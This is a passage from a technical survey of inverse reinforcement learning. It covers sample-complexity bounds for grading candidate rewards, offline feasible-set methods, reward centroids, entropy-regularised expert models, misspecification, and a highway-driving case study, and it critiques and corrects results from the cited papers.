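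$$\frac{8H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{4}{\delta}$$

expert trajectories are enough for one reward, where $\delta/2$ is the chance of failure allowed for this part. For ten steps, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is 3,506 trajectories, whatever the number of states. A list of a thousand candidate rewards needs only 9,032.

To grade all linear rewards at once in a linear environment, CATY-IRL needs on the order of $H^3 d\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ expert trajectories and $H^5 d\,(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ exploratory ones, up to logarithmic factors. Neither number depends on $|\mathcal{S}|$. Without linear structure, the number of exploratory trajectories needed is $H^3|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|(|\mathcal{S}|+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. The 2024 paper proves that no algorithm that grades every reward can do substantially better in this case, but leaves open whether the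 linear rate is also the best possible.

Estimation error can put a reward on the wrong side of the threshold, but the analyst can choose whether to avoid wrong rejections or wrong acceptances. Suppose the aim is to accept rewards with a true loss of at most $\Delta$. A cutoff of $\Delta+\varepsilon$ on the estimated loss accepts all of these rewards, but may also accept some with a true loss as high as $\Delta+2\varepsilon$. A cutoff of $\Delta-\varepsilon$ accepts only rewards with a true loss of at most $\Delta$, but may reject some whose true loss is between $\Delta-2\varepsilon$ and $\Delta$. Both guarantees hold for all the graded rewards at once with probability at least $1-\delta$.

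### Best and worst loss with a fixed dataset

A learner with a fixed dataset can still estimate the expert's average total, but it may be unable to estimate the best possible total, which can depend on actions nobody tried. As the two environments with $q=0$ and $q=1$ showed, identical data can come from an expert who loses nothing and from one who loses 1. In their 2025 paper, Lazzati and colleagues therefore define two grades over $\mathcal{P}$, the set of environments that unlimited data from the behaviour policy can't rule out:

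$$\ell^{\text{best}}(r) = \min_{p'\in\mathcal{P}} \ell(r;p'), \qquad \ell^{\text{worst}}(r) = \max_{p'\in\mathcal{P}} \ell(r;p').$$

The true loss is between the two. If the worst loss is at most $\Delta$, the true loss is too, and if the best loss is above $\Delta$, so is the true one. With a threshold of zero, the rewards whose worst loss is zero form the sub-feasible set, and the rewards whose best loss is zero form the super-feasible set. (One line of the paper prints these inclusions in reverse, but its own definitions give this order.)

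In the two-step environment with expert-only data, suppose again that $a_2$ leads to $s_1$ or $s_2$ with unknown probability $q$. For a reward that makes $a_1$ the best action in $s_1$, the expert's loss is

$$\ell(r) = \max\bigl(0,\; q\,(v-u) - (x-y)\bigr),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the rewards for $a_1$ and $a_2$ at the start, and $u$ and $v$ are the best rewards available in $s_1$ and $s_2$. Setting $q$ to 0 and 1 gives the two extremes.

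| Reward | Best loss | Worst loss | Accepted at a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | in every environment |
| The worked example | 0 | 0 | in every environment |
| 0.05 for $a_2$ at the start, −1 in $s_2$ | 0 | 0.05 | in every environment |
| 0.1 for $a_2$ at the start, 0 otherwise | 0.1 | 0.1 | in every environment |
| 0.75 for $a_2$ at the start, −1 in $s_2$ | 0 | 0.75 | in some |
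| 1 at the start and in $s_2$, 0 in $s_1$ | 0 | 1 | in some |
| 1 for $a_2$ at the start, 0 otherwise | 1 | 1 | in none |

The version for imperfect experts compares the range of possible losses with the range from $L$ to $U$ known to contain the expert's loss. The best grade is zero if the two ranges overlap, and otherwise it is the gap between them. The worst grade is the furthest that any possible loss falls outside the range from $L$ to $U$. For an expert known to lose between 0.1 and 0.5, the reward with 0.75 for $a_2$ gets a best grade of 0 and a worst grade of 0.25.

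### CATY-OFF-IRL

CATY-OFF-IRL estimates both grades from a fixed dataset. It estimates the expert's average total reward from the expert's trajectories, as CATY-IRL does. It estimates the behaviour policy's support and the transition probabilities as IRLO does.

The algorithm then runs extended value iteration twice, choosing the best action in every state. Assuming the best next state after every unseen pair gives the largest optimal total, and assuming the worst gives the smallest. Subtracting the expert's average from these totals gives the worst and best losses, respectively. The algorithm compares each loss with the threshold and returns two yes-or-no verdicts. If both losses pass, the reward is acceptable in every environment consistent with the data, and if neither passes, it is acceptable in none. If only the best loss passes, whether the reward is acceptable depends on transitions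 missing from the data.

Like IRLO, CATY-OFF-IRL treats its estimated probabilities as exact, but grading rewards makes small errors less damaging. In the earlier example where $q$ is 0.7 but eight of ten plays of $a_2$ led to $s_2$, IRLO wrongly accepts the reward that gives 0.75 for $a_2$ and −1 in $s_2$. The expert's true loss under this reward is 0.05, and CATY-OFF-IRL estimates both losses as 0, so each estimate is off by only 0.05. If the dataset contained no plays of $a_2$, the estimates would be 0 and 0.75, and the second would be far off.

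The guarantee holds for finite problems with a single start state, both for perfect experts and for experts whose loss lies in any known range. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated best and worst losses are both within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones for all the rewards being graded. The table gives how many trajectories suffice, omitting constants and some logarithmic factors. As before, $Z$ is the number of state-action-step triples that the behaviour policy visits, and $\rho_{\min}$ (the paper's $d_{\min}$) is the smallest of their probabilities under that policy.

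| Rewards to grade | Expert trajectories | Behaviour trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| One | $H^2\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^5\log^2(Z/\delta)/(\varepsilon^2\rho_{\min})$ |
| Any number | $H^3\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert\lvert\mathcal{A}\rvert\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^4\bigl(\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert+\log(Z/\delta)\bigr)\log(Z/\delta)/(\varepsilon^2\rho_{\min})$ |

Both entries for behaviour trajectories have a further term, $\log(1/\delta)/\log(1/(1-\rho_{\min}))$, for seeing every pair in the support at least once. If we drop the logarithm of $Z$, the main rate for any number of rewards is

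$$\frac{H^4\,\bigl(|\mathcal{S}|+\log(1/\delta)\bigr)\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,\rho_{\min}}.$$

The factor $H^4/\rho_{\min}$ arises because the best policy for some reward may keep visiting the pairs that are rarest in the data. With $\tau$ trajectories, the transition error at such a pair is about $\sqrt{L/(\tau\rho_{\min})}$, where $L=(|\mathcal{S}|+\log(1/\delta))\log(1/\delta)$. Each error can change the total later reward by up to about $H$ times its size, and there are $H$ steps, so the error in the best total reward is about $H^2\sqrt{L/(\tau\rho_{\min})}$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $\tau$ gives the rate.

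For a single reward, the algorithm splits the behaviour data into $H$ parts and uses one for each step. The transition estimates at a step are then independent of the later values they multiply, which removes the factor $|\mathcal{S}|$ but leaves less data for each step. In the earlier example with ten steps, 100 states, $Z=5{,}000$ and $\rho_{\min}=0.0001$, the two bounds are about equal once the logarithm of $Z$ is included. The split helps only when there are many more states than steps.

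Without that logarithm, the rate for any number of rewards comes to about 30 billion trajectories in the same example with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.05$. The rate depends on $D_{\max}$ in the same way as IRLO's bound, so grading doesn't reduce the effect of missing or rare data on the number of trajectories needed. CATY-OFF-IRL avoids PIRLO's $H^6$ term but lacks PIRLO's guarantee that sampling error will only leave more rewards undecided.

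Two of the paper's remarks about the theorem need correcting. One is that $1/\rho_{\min}$ is at most $Z$, which would limit the effect of poor coverage. In the example, however, $1/\rho_{\min}$ is 10,000 and $Z$ is 5,000. The probabilities add up to 1 at each step, so $1/\rho_{\min}$ is at least $Z/H$, and a single rarely tried action can make it as large as we like.

The paper also describes it as an advantage that the theorem doesn't require the behaviour policy to cover the expert's path. The definitions compute the expert's total separately in each possible environment, but the algorithm and the proof use its value in the true environment. The two totals agree when the behaviour data cover the expert's path, but can differ otherwise. Suppose the behaviour policy always starts with $a_2$, which leads to $s_1$, and the expert always starts with $a_1$, which also leads to $s_1$. Let the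 reward be 1 in $s_2$ and 0 elsewhere. The behaviour data are consistent with an environment where $a_1$ leads to $s_2$, so the largest optimal total is 1. The algorithm subtracts the expert's actual total of 0 and reports a worst loss of 1. But the expert would also collect 1 in that environment, so the worst loss is 0 by the paper's definition. More behaviour data wouldn't remove this error. Using the expert's trajectories as well to estimate the transitions would fix it here, because they show that $a_1$ leads to $s_1$.

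### What a positive threshold allows

With data from a deterministic expert alone, a surely feasible reward can never give more for an untried action than for the expert's action. Lazzati and colleagues point out that a positive threshold relaxes this restriction. In the two-step environment, the worst loss is at most $\Delta$ when

$$x - y \;\ge\; \max(0,\,v-u) - \Delta,$$

so $a_2$ can now give up to $\Delta$ more than $a_1$ at the start.

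In longer problems, this allowance covers the whole run. The data can't rule out an environment where every untried action leads to the same states as the expert's action. An agent there could take the action with the highest immediate reward at every step and still pass through the same states as the expert. The total extra reward it collects over the run is a loss for the expert, so that total can't exceed $\Delta$. Suppose the guest who always declines wine attends ten parties and the threshold is 0.5. An accepted reward can then make wine more pleasant than the guest's usual drink by at most 0.05 per party on average.

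The same threshold also accepts rewards under which the expert made a mistake. At a threshold of 0.1, the reward with 0.05 for $a_2$ and −1 in $s_2$ passes, and it explains the refusal of $a_2$ by a bad consequence if $q$ is at least 0.05. But the reward with 0.1 for $a_2$ and 0 everywhere else also passes, although the expert then loses 0.1 whatever $q$ is. To accept the stronger version, with 0.75 for $a_2$, the threshold must be at least 0.75, and it then also accepts a reward under which the expert gives up 0.75 for no reason. A threshold can therefore readmit explanations based on self-restraint, but only evidence about where $a_2$ leads can separate them from explanations based on error.

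### Large environments without exploration

CATY-IRL handles large linear environments when the learner can explore, and CATY-OFF-IRL handles fixed datasets when the environment is small. In 2025, Lazzati and colleagues left open the case of a fixed dataset from a large linear environment. Their best and worst losses depend on which individual state-action pairs the behaviour policy visits, and the guarantee depends on the rarest of these pairs. With very many states, most pairs never occur in the data and $\rho_{\min}$ is close to zero, even if the data contain ample information about every feature.

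A suitable definition would probably measure coverage through the features, as ordinary offline reinforcement learning does. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes two ways this can fail. The learner becomes too cautious if the features are right but the data cover them poorly. If the features are wrong, a learner with plentiful data confidently fits the wrong function, and neither pessimism nor more data can correct it. Inverse learning would face both problems, and would also require finding the best and worst totals over all linear environments that fit the data.

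The gap still appears to be open at the end of 2026, although two later papers come close to it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives finite-sample bounds, under coverage assumptions, for recovering one normalised reward from estimates of the expert's action probabilities and a Q-function. It doesn't bound the loss over all environments that fit the data. The offline algorithm of Kim and colleagues works with function approximation and limits each demonstrator's loss much as the grades here do, but it checks the consistency of rewards and values only at pairs that occur in the data, and it has no finite-sample guarantee.

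## Choosing one reward and assuming more about the expert

Training an agent, or saying what a person was aiming at, usually requires a single reward, but the feasible set contains many, including the useless reward of zero everywhere. One can pick the reward that best separates the expert from a poor policy, or average over the set. Both methods choose among rewards that the data leave open. One can instead assume that the expert chooses partly at random, in a way that reveals how much better one action is than another. This assumption can rule out some of the rewards, but only if it is true.

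### Optimality as linear constraints

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, estimate the feasible set from the expert's trajectories alone and then select one reward from it. They wanted a set that a computer can search easily, so they bound it with linear constraints. Zhao and colleagues subtract a nonlinear penalty, which produces an irregular set that is harder to search.

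Their problems have no last step, and a factor of $\gamma$ per step discounts later rewards. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. These shares add up to 1, and the policy's total reward, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is $\sum r\,d^{\pi}$. A table of nonnegative numbers $d$ belongs to some policy exactly when the flow into each state equals the flow out of it:

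$$\sum_a d(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,p(s'\mid s,a),$$

where $\mu_0$ is the distribution of start states. Finding the best policy therefore means maximising a linear function under linear constraints, which is a linear program. The theory of linear programs supplies a test of optimality. The expert's table $d^E$ is the best one exactly when some function $V$ satisfies

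$$V(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] \ \text{ for all } s,a, \qquad (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}[V(s)] = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d^E(s,a).$$

In ordinary planning, $r$ is known. Here the data give estimates of $d^E$ and the transition probabilities, and the unknowns are $r$ and $V$. Both conditions are linear in $r$ and $V$.

The slack in the inequality, $V(s)-r(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, is the function $A$ from the reward mapping. Weighting it by any policy's shares and adding up gives

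$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}[V(s)] - \sum_{s,a} r\,d^{\pi} = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}A \;\ge\; 0.$$

For the expert, the left side is called the duality gap. If it is zero, $A$ is zero at every state and action the expert visits. If it is at most $\varepsilon_g$, no policy's total can exceed the expert's by more than $\varepsilon_g$, because no policy's total can exceed the first term.

Sampling error complicates this. Under the estimated transition probabilities, the true shares of a policy may violate the flow equations slightly, so Kim, Zhang and colleagues tolerate small violations. In one version, the violations may add up to at most $\varepsilon_x$ over all states. The condition on the gap then becomes

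$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}[V(s)] + \varepsilon_x \max_s |V(s)| - \sum_{s,a} r\,\hat d^E \;\le\; \varepsilon_g.$$

The extra term makes the condition harder to meet, especially for explanations that rely on large future values. Scarce data therefore shrink the set, as they shrink PIRLO's inner set. The zero reward always meets the condition, and if $\varepsilon_g$ is too small, few other rewards may meet it.

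### The coverage this method needs

The guarantee compares the expert only with policies that visit each state-action pair at most $B$ times as often as the expert does. With $N$ trajectories of $H$ steps, the following holds with probability at least $1-3\delta$ for every reward in the estimated set. No such policy beats the expert by more than

$$\varepsilon_g + (1+B)\gamma^H + (1-\gamma^H)\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}} + B(1-\gamma^H)\sqrt{\frac{2|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

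The second term comes from cutting off the trajectories after $H$ steps, so collecting more trajectories doesn't reduce it. With $\gamma=0.95$ and $H=20$, the values in the paper's experiments, the term is 0.72 for $B=1$. For $B=5$ it exceeds 2, the largest possible loss on this scale. Bringing it below 0.1 with $B=10$ requires trajectories of at least 92 steps. For ten states, two actions and $\delta=0.05$, about 1.5 million trajectories of that length bring the last term down to 0.1.

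The paper also says that a large enough $B$ covers every policy, which is true only if the expert visits every state-action pair that other policies visit. Suppose there is one state and the expert always plays $a_1$. Consider a reward of −1 for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$, with $V=-1/(1-\gamma)$. The gap is zero, and the constraint holds for $a_1$ but fails for $a_2$. However, the algorithm multiplies each constraint by the pair's recorded frequency, so for $a_2$ it checks only that $0\ge 0$. With enough long trajectories and a small positive tolerance, the set therefore contains a reward under which the expert does as badly as possible. The theorem's proof fails here because it sets the ratio of visits to zero at pairs the expert never visits, when the ratio should be infinite. For a deterministic expert, the guarantee is then trivial, since the only policy it properly covers behaves exactly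 like the expert.

### Picking the reward with the largest gap

To avoid the zero reward, Kim, Zhang and colleagues choose the reward in the estimated set that maximises

$$\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\left(\hat d^E(s,a) - \hat d^{\text{poor}}(s,a)\right),$$

where $\hat d^{\text{poor}}$ describes a policy that is probably bad, such as choosing uniformly at random. The zero reward scores zero, so any reward that separates the two policies beats it. The belief that random behaviour is bad comes from the analyst. The method also needs trajectories from the poor policy, so it stays offline only if someone has already recorded them.

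The algorithm assigns a reward of 0 to every state-action pair missing from the expert's data. In the two-step environment with plenty of expert data, it then maximizes the gap by choosing a reward of 1 for $a_1$ at the start and in $s_1$. On the expert's path, this equals the penalty reward plus 1, so the selected reward only reflects what the expert did. The random policy's trajectories would show where $a_2$ leads, but the method uses them only to estimate how often that policy visits each pair. Kim, Zhang and colleagues leave demonstrations from other policies to future work.

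Their experiments used random environments with ten states and two actions. The true reward was 1.0 for one action and 0.9 for the other in every state. They ran 200 trials at each sample size and measured the total difference between the state-action shares of two policies, the best one under the true reward and the best one under the estimated reward. The linear program generally had a smaller error than a maximum-likelihood method. A tolerance $\varepsilon_g$ of $0.001/\sqrt{N}$ worked better than $0.01/\sqrt{N}$, and adding comparisons between trajectories helped further. This measure is severe because an agent that always took the worse action would get the maximum error of 2 while still collecting 90% of the highest possible total reward. It also tests imitation and doesn't show whether the estimated reward would carry over to a new environment.

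### Averaging the feasible set

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) starts from the problem that different feasible rewards can make different behaviour optimal in the new environment. A learner could adopt any feasible reward and hope it is the right one, or it could guard against the worst feasible reward. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) had already developed the second approach, with an algorithm for judging which of two policies is preferable. In the earlier examples, the new action leads from the start to $s_2$ and gives the same reward as $a_1$. With rewards between −1 and 1, $s_2$ may be up to 2 better or worse than $s_1$. A learner that minimises its largest possible loss would toss a fair coin to choose between the two actions, which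 limits the expected loss to 1.

The newer paper instead minimises the average loss over the feasible set. A policy's loss is the best possible total reward minus the policy's own total. The best total is the same whichever policy the learner picks, and the policy's own total is linear in the reward, so the policy with the smallest average loss is the one that is best under the average reward. Lazzati and Metelli call this average reward the reward centroid.

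The full feasible set is unbounded, so they average over a bounded part of it. For a deterministic expert who acts optimally, the centroid has a simple form after rescaling:

$$\bar r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the expert visits } s \text{ and plays } a \text{ there,}\\ 0 & \text{if the expert visits } s \text{ and plays another action,}\\ 1/|\mathcal{A}| & \text{if the expert never visits } s.\end{cases}$$

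This follows from the reward mapping, because Lazzati and Metelli bound the size of $V$ and $A$ and weight all rewards within those bounds equally. Positive and negative values of $V$ are equally common, so $V$ averages to zero and the shaping terms disappear. $A$ has the same average for every non-expert action, so they all get the same penalty. In an unvisited state, each action is best under an equal share of the rewards in the set, which gives the value $1/|\mathcal{A}|$.

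On the expert's path, this is again the penalty reward with 1 added. The set contains rewards under which the expert avoids an action because of its consequences, but averaging cancels them out. In the two-step environment, an agent planning with the centroid would not take the new route to $s_2$, even if the expert would have valued $s_2$ highly. The agent can get a reward of 1 in $s_1$ by repeating the expert's action, but only 0.5 in $s_2$ whatever it does.

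The paper's simulations, on a ten-by-ten grid with four arrow actions and one for staying put, show the same tendency to replay the expert's actions. In the new environment the arrows are reversed, so pressing left moves the agent right, and in some runs parts of the grid are off limits. The agent behaves much like one that tries to match the expert's state-action frequencies as closely as possible, except that it gives all visited states equal weight. This behavior is appropriate if the expert cared about which actions it took, but if the expert pressed an arrow only to get somewhere, repeating that action with the arrows reversed moves the agent in the wrong direction.

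The centroid requires little coverage. The learner only has to see each state on the expert's path once, and for a deterministic expert it then knows the centroid exactly there. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this takes

$$N \ge \frac{1}{p_{\min}}\,\ln\frac{|\mathcal{S}_E|}{\delta}$$

trajectories, where $\mathcal{S}_E$ is the set of states the expert visits and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that a trajectory includes a given one of them. (The theorem assumes trajectories at least as long as the number of states.) The transition probabilities don't enter the formula because the centroid contains nothing about consequences.

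### How the average depends on the weights

Lazzati and Metelli show that averaging with equal weight on all rewards between −1 and 1, as earlier Bayesian work did, favours some policies before the learner has seen any data. For example, suppose an agent in one state can stay there by playing $a_1$ or move by playing $a_2$ to a second state, where both actions keep it. If the agent is very patient, the one-off reward for moving hardly matters. Staying is then best only if its reward is higher than both rewards in the second state. This has probability one third under equal weighting, so leaving is twice as likely to be best as staying.

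Their own weighting gives every deterministic policy the same share, but this may not hold in the new environment, where the agent has to act. They present the weighting as a mathematical device, not a belief about the expert's reward.

The weighting also affects how the average reward explains the expert's preference for $a_1$. In the earlier two-step environment with $q=1$, $a_2$ always leads to $s_2$. Let both actions give the same reward at the second step, which leaves four rewards to choose. If we draw these uniformly between −1 and 1 and keep the draws in which $a_1$ is the better first action, the averages are 0.23 for $a_1$ and $s_1$, and −0.23 for $a_2$ and $s_2$. Half of the preference then comes from the action and half from the destination. If we draw $V$ and $A$ uniformly instead, $V$ averages to zero in both destinations and all of the preference comes from the action. The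 data are the same in both cases, and collecting more wouldn't show us which average is right.

### Experts who choose at random

A deterministic expert reveals only that $A$ is never negative. An expert who chooses better actions more often, but not always, can reveal its size. In the standard model, the probability of an action is proportional to its exponentiated Q-value:

$$\pi^E_h(a\mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q_h(s,a)-V_h(s)}{\lambda}\right), \qquad V_h(s) = \lambda\ln\sum_a \exp\left(\frac{Q_h(s,a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

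The temperature $\lambda$ sets how random the choices are. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) explain in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that this rule can arise in two ways. The expert may value variety in its own choices, which the model represents by adding an entropy bonus to the reward. Or the expert may act optimally in response to temporary influences on each option that the analyst can't see, if those influences follow a particular distribution.

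Taking logarithms for two actions in the same state gives

$$Q_h(s,a)-Q_h(s,b) = \lambda\ln\frac{\pi^E_h(a\mid s)}{\pi^E_h(b\mid s)}.$$

If the expert plays $a_1$ 90% of the time and $a_2$ 10% of the time, the difference at temperature one is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. An even split means the two actions are equally good.

Since $Q_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V_{h+1}(s')]$, the reward is

$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \mathbb{E}\left[V_{h+1}(s')\right] + \lambda\ln\pi^E_h(a\mid s).$$

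This is the reward mapping with $-A$ replaced by a quantity the learner can estimate, but $V$ remains free. If we compute the reward from this formula using any $V$ with $V_{H+1}=0$, working backwards from the last step gives $V$ as the value function and $\pi^E$ as the policy, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding result for discounted problems in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*. In the two-step environment, this expert leaves three unknowns open instead of the six left by the deterministic expert.

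### Choosing the value function

Some questions don't depend on the choice of $V$. Van der Laan and colleagues show that $\ln\pi^E$ can replace the reward when comparing any two policies, provided that the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same, because the shaping terms change every policy's total reward by the same amount. Their results also cover an expert who loses an option and re-optimises over the rest, so an analyst could predict what a customer would do if a platform dropped a product, and how much the customer would lose.

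A new environment is different. Suppose $q=1$ and the expert plays $a_1$ 90% of the time at the start and in $s_1$, but half the time in $s_2$. The table shows three rewards that fit this behaviour exactly at temperature one. The last column gives the odds that the expert would choose the new route to $s_2$ over $a_1$.

| Rule for choosing $V$ | $a_1$ at start | $a_2$ at start | $V(s_1)$ | $V(s_2)$ | New route against $a_1$ |
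|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_2$ always gives 0 | 0.59 | 0 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 1 to 5 |
| $a_1$ always gives 0 | 0 | −2.79 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 1.8 to 1 |
| $V$ is zero everywhere | −0.11 | −2.30 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 |

Economists often set the reward for a reference action, such as doing nothing, with a rule like those in the top two rows. The rule can reflect real knowledge, but if it is only a convention, the prediction is also only a convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises the rule by fixing the average reward in each state under a reference policy. The bottom row is the centroid that Lazzati and Metelli derive for this kind of expert when it visits every state. Belomestny and colleagues choose the reward with the smallest average square along the expert's path. That reward is unique, but choosing it is also a convention.

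### Random choices as a source of coverage

An expert who randomises also explores. In the example, one trajectory in ten starts with $a_2$, so a thousand trajectories contain about a hundred observations of where that action leads, and the learner can estimate $q$ without a second dataset. With unlimited data, the expert's trajectories include every state that any policy could reach from the recorded start.

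With finite data, however, coverage drops quickly away from the expert's usual path. A state that the expert reaches only through five successive choices, each with 10% probability, appears on average once in 100,000 trajectories. A state that is reachable in a new environment but not in the recorded one never appears, and the choice frequencies do not show what the expert would do there.

Strong preferences are also hard to measure. With a Q-difference of 10 at temperature one, the expert takes the worse of two actions about once in 22,000 visits. If that action never appears in the data, the learner can infer that it is worse but can't estimate by how much. Even for the 90 to 10 split, a hundred visits give an estimated difference of 2.2 with a standard error of 0.33, and a thousand visits reduce the error to 0.11.

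### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

The table compares four sets of results. In each case, $n$ is the amount of data, and the rates omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Work | Target | Main coverage assumption | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Just Classification and a Few Regressions* | Reward under a normalisation | Data cover the reference policy's states and actions | error $1/\sqrt{n}$ for simple function classes |
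| Van der Laan and colleagues | Policy values and similar summaries, with confidence intervals | Positive lower limits on action probabilities and on state and transition densities | error $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Belomestny and colleagues | Reward with the smallest average square | A positive lower limit on action probabilities; the expert's run settles quickly into its long-run pattern | squared error $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+k)}$ |
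| *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Weights of a reward linear in known features | Every change in the weights changes behaviour | squared error $1/n$ |

In *Just Classification*, a learner estimates the expert's action probabilities with any standard classifier and then solves a linear equation for a Q-function. The error bound grows with the square root of the largest ratio between the reference policy's action probabilities and the expert's. If the expert takes the reference action 5% of the time, this factor alone is about 4.5. Two further ratios measure how well the data cover the states that the reference policy visits.

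The paper's simulations compare the method with DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns part of the solution only from data points where the reference action was taken. With 200 trajectories and the reference action making up 16% of the data, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.91 for the new method and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and the reference action at 25%, the errors were 0.60 for the new method and 0.70 for DeepPQR. In this larger dataset, the correlation with the true reward was only 0.73 for both methods, even though the simulated expert followed the assumed choice rule exactly.

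Van der Laan and colleagues need stronger overlap to get valid confidence intervals. They assume a positive lower bound on transition densities, so any state can follow any other. This rules out environments like the two-step one, where $a_1$ never leads to $s_2$. They also assume the analyst knows the discount factor.

In Belomestny and colleagues' rate, $k$ is the number of dimensions of the state and $\beta$ measures how smoothly the Q-function varies. With $\beta=2$, halving the squared error takes 2.8 times as much data in two dimensions and 11 times as much in ten. They prove a lower bound with the same dependence on $n$. Their upper bound depends on the lowest action probability only through its logarithm, whereas the bound in *Just Classification* grows as one over the square root of that probability. But Belomestny and colleagues measure error along the expert's own path, so the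 error can be small even if the estimate is poor in states the expert rarely reaches.

*Fast Rates* has the same rate in $n$ as the first two works in the table, since a squared error of $1/n$ is an error of $1/\sqrt{n}$. It assumes that the reward is linear in features the analyst has chosen and that no two sets of weights produce the same behaviour, instead of requiring the data to cover all states. The choice of features then resolves the ambiguity that $V$ left. The algorithm must also compute the best policy for each candidate reward, so it needs access to the environment, which a learner with only a fixed dataset lacks. If no reward in the class fits the expert, the estimate still approaches the best available fit, but that reward may not reflect what the expert wants.

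### When the randomness is of another kind

All of these results assume that the frequency of an action measures its value. Even if the model is right, choices reveal only the reward divided by the temperature $\lambda$. The 90 to 10 split means a difference in value of 2.2 at a temperature of 1, but 1.1 at a temperature of 0.5. This scaling doesn't change the ranking of policies, but the analyst can't say how strong a preference is without an outside measure of $\lambda$.

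The ranking can also be wrong if the randomness has another source. Suppose a person always knows which of two actions is better, but one time in five picks at random without looking. The split is then 90 to 10 in every state, so the model always infers a difference of 2.2, even if one mistake really lowers the reward by 0.01 and another by 10. An agent trained on the inferred reward would treat the two mistakes as equally serious, and more data would only make the estimate of 2.2 more precise.

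*Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person in a grid who looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward without noticing a distant one. An analyst who assumes the standard kind of randomness in the person's choices concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. In simulations with random environments and a driving task, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more harm than irrationality whose form the analyst knew.

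In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate worked out how far a demonstrator can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes faulty. Their analysis treated two rewards as either equivalent or not, so it couldn't distinguish small errors from large ones. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the size of the error, using a distance that is zero when two rewards rank all policies alike. They conclude that a very mild error in the assumed model can cause a very large error in the reward. This can happen, for example, when the reward is inferred from the logarithm of action frequencies. If slips raise an action's frequency from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, behaviour barely changes, but the inferred Q-difference falls by about 2.3.

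A good fit to data from one environment doesn't show that the assumption about the expert's randomness is right, because any policy that gives every action a positive probability fits the model perfectly with $\ln\pi^E$ as the reward. Data from a second environment could reveal a wrong assumption, because a single reward would then have to fit the expert's choices in both.

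## What static records of human behaviour can support

In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Lazzati and colleagues tried PIRLO on data from ten people who had driven on a simulated three-lane highway with other traffic. Each trajectory has 400 steps, and at each step the driver could turn left, turn right or continue forward.

PIRLO needs a finite list of states, but the recordings describe each moment with 25 measurements, such as the speeds and positions of the cars. The researchers reduced these to five features, which give 80 states: whether the way is free on the left, on the right and ahead, whether the car is changing lane, and which of five speed bands it is in. They treated one driver at a time as the expert and pooled all ten drivers' trajectories as the behaviour data, so the other drivers' trajectories could show where actions the expert hadn't tried lead. The table gives the number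 of drivers who received each verdict.

| Candidate reward | Surely feasible | Undecided | Surely infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for whatever the driver did | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative for a blocked right lane, a car ahead or a lane change | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| The same reward with its signs reversed | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The only reward that passed for certain restates what the driver did. The plausible reward, which is based on an earlier analysis of the same drivers, never passed. The reversed reward, which assumes that drivers like being stuck behind another car, was rejected for all ten drivers. This is a real result, but few people would have thought that reward plausible.

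The four rejections of the plausible reward may reflect real differences between drivers, since all four come from two groups that the earlier analysis had identified. But the way the states were coded could also have caused them. A gap just big enough to pull into and a long empty lane both count as "free", so a driver who changes lane only in the second case seems to act randomly in the same state. PIRLO's theory assumes that a driver always does the same thing in the same state, and Lazzati and colleagues report that their coarse states made the drivers look more random.

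It is also unclear why six verdicts were undecided. The theory treats each time step separately, which gives 96,000 combinations of state, action and step. Many of these probably had few or no visits. Running IRLO as well would have helped separate sampling error from gaps in coverage.

The researchers also removed pooled data that fell into a corner case the guarantee excludes. If they had kept these data, even the first reward would have failed the inner test. That reward should pass in any environment, so it is a useful control. If it fails, the record does not meet the test's conditions, and the results for the other rewards are unreliable too.

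### A clinic that almost never uses one treatment

A hypothetical clinic has treated 5,000 patients with the same recorded condition. Its regular clinicians always choose treatment A, after which 60% of patients recover. Visiting doctors gave treatment B to four patients. An analyst treats the regular clinicians as the expert and includes both groups' decisions in the behaviour data.

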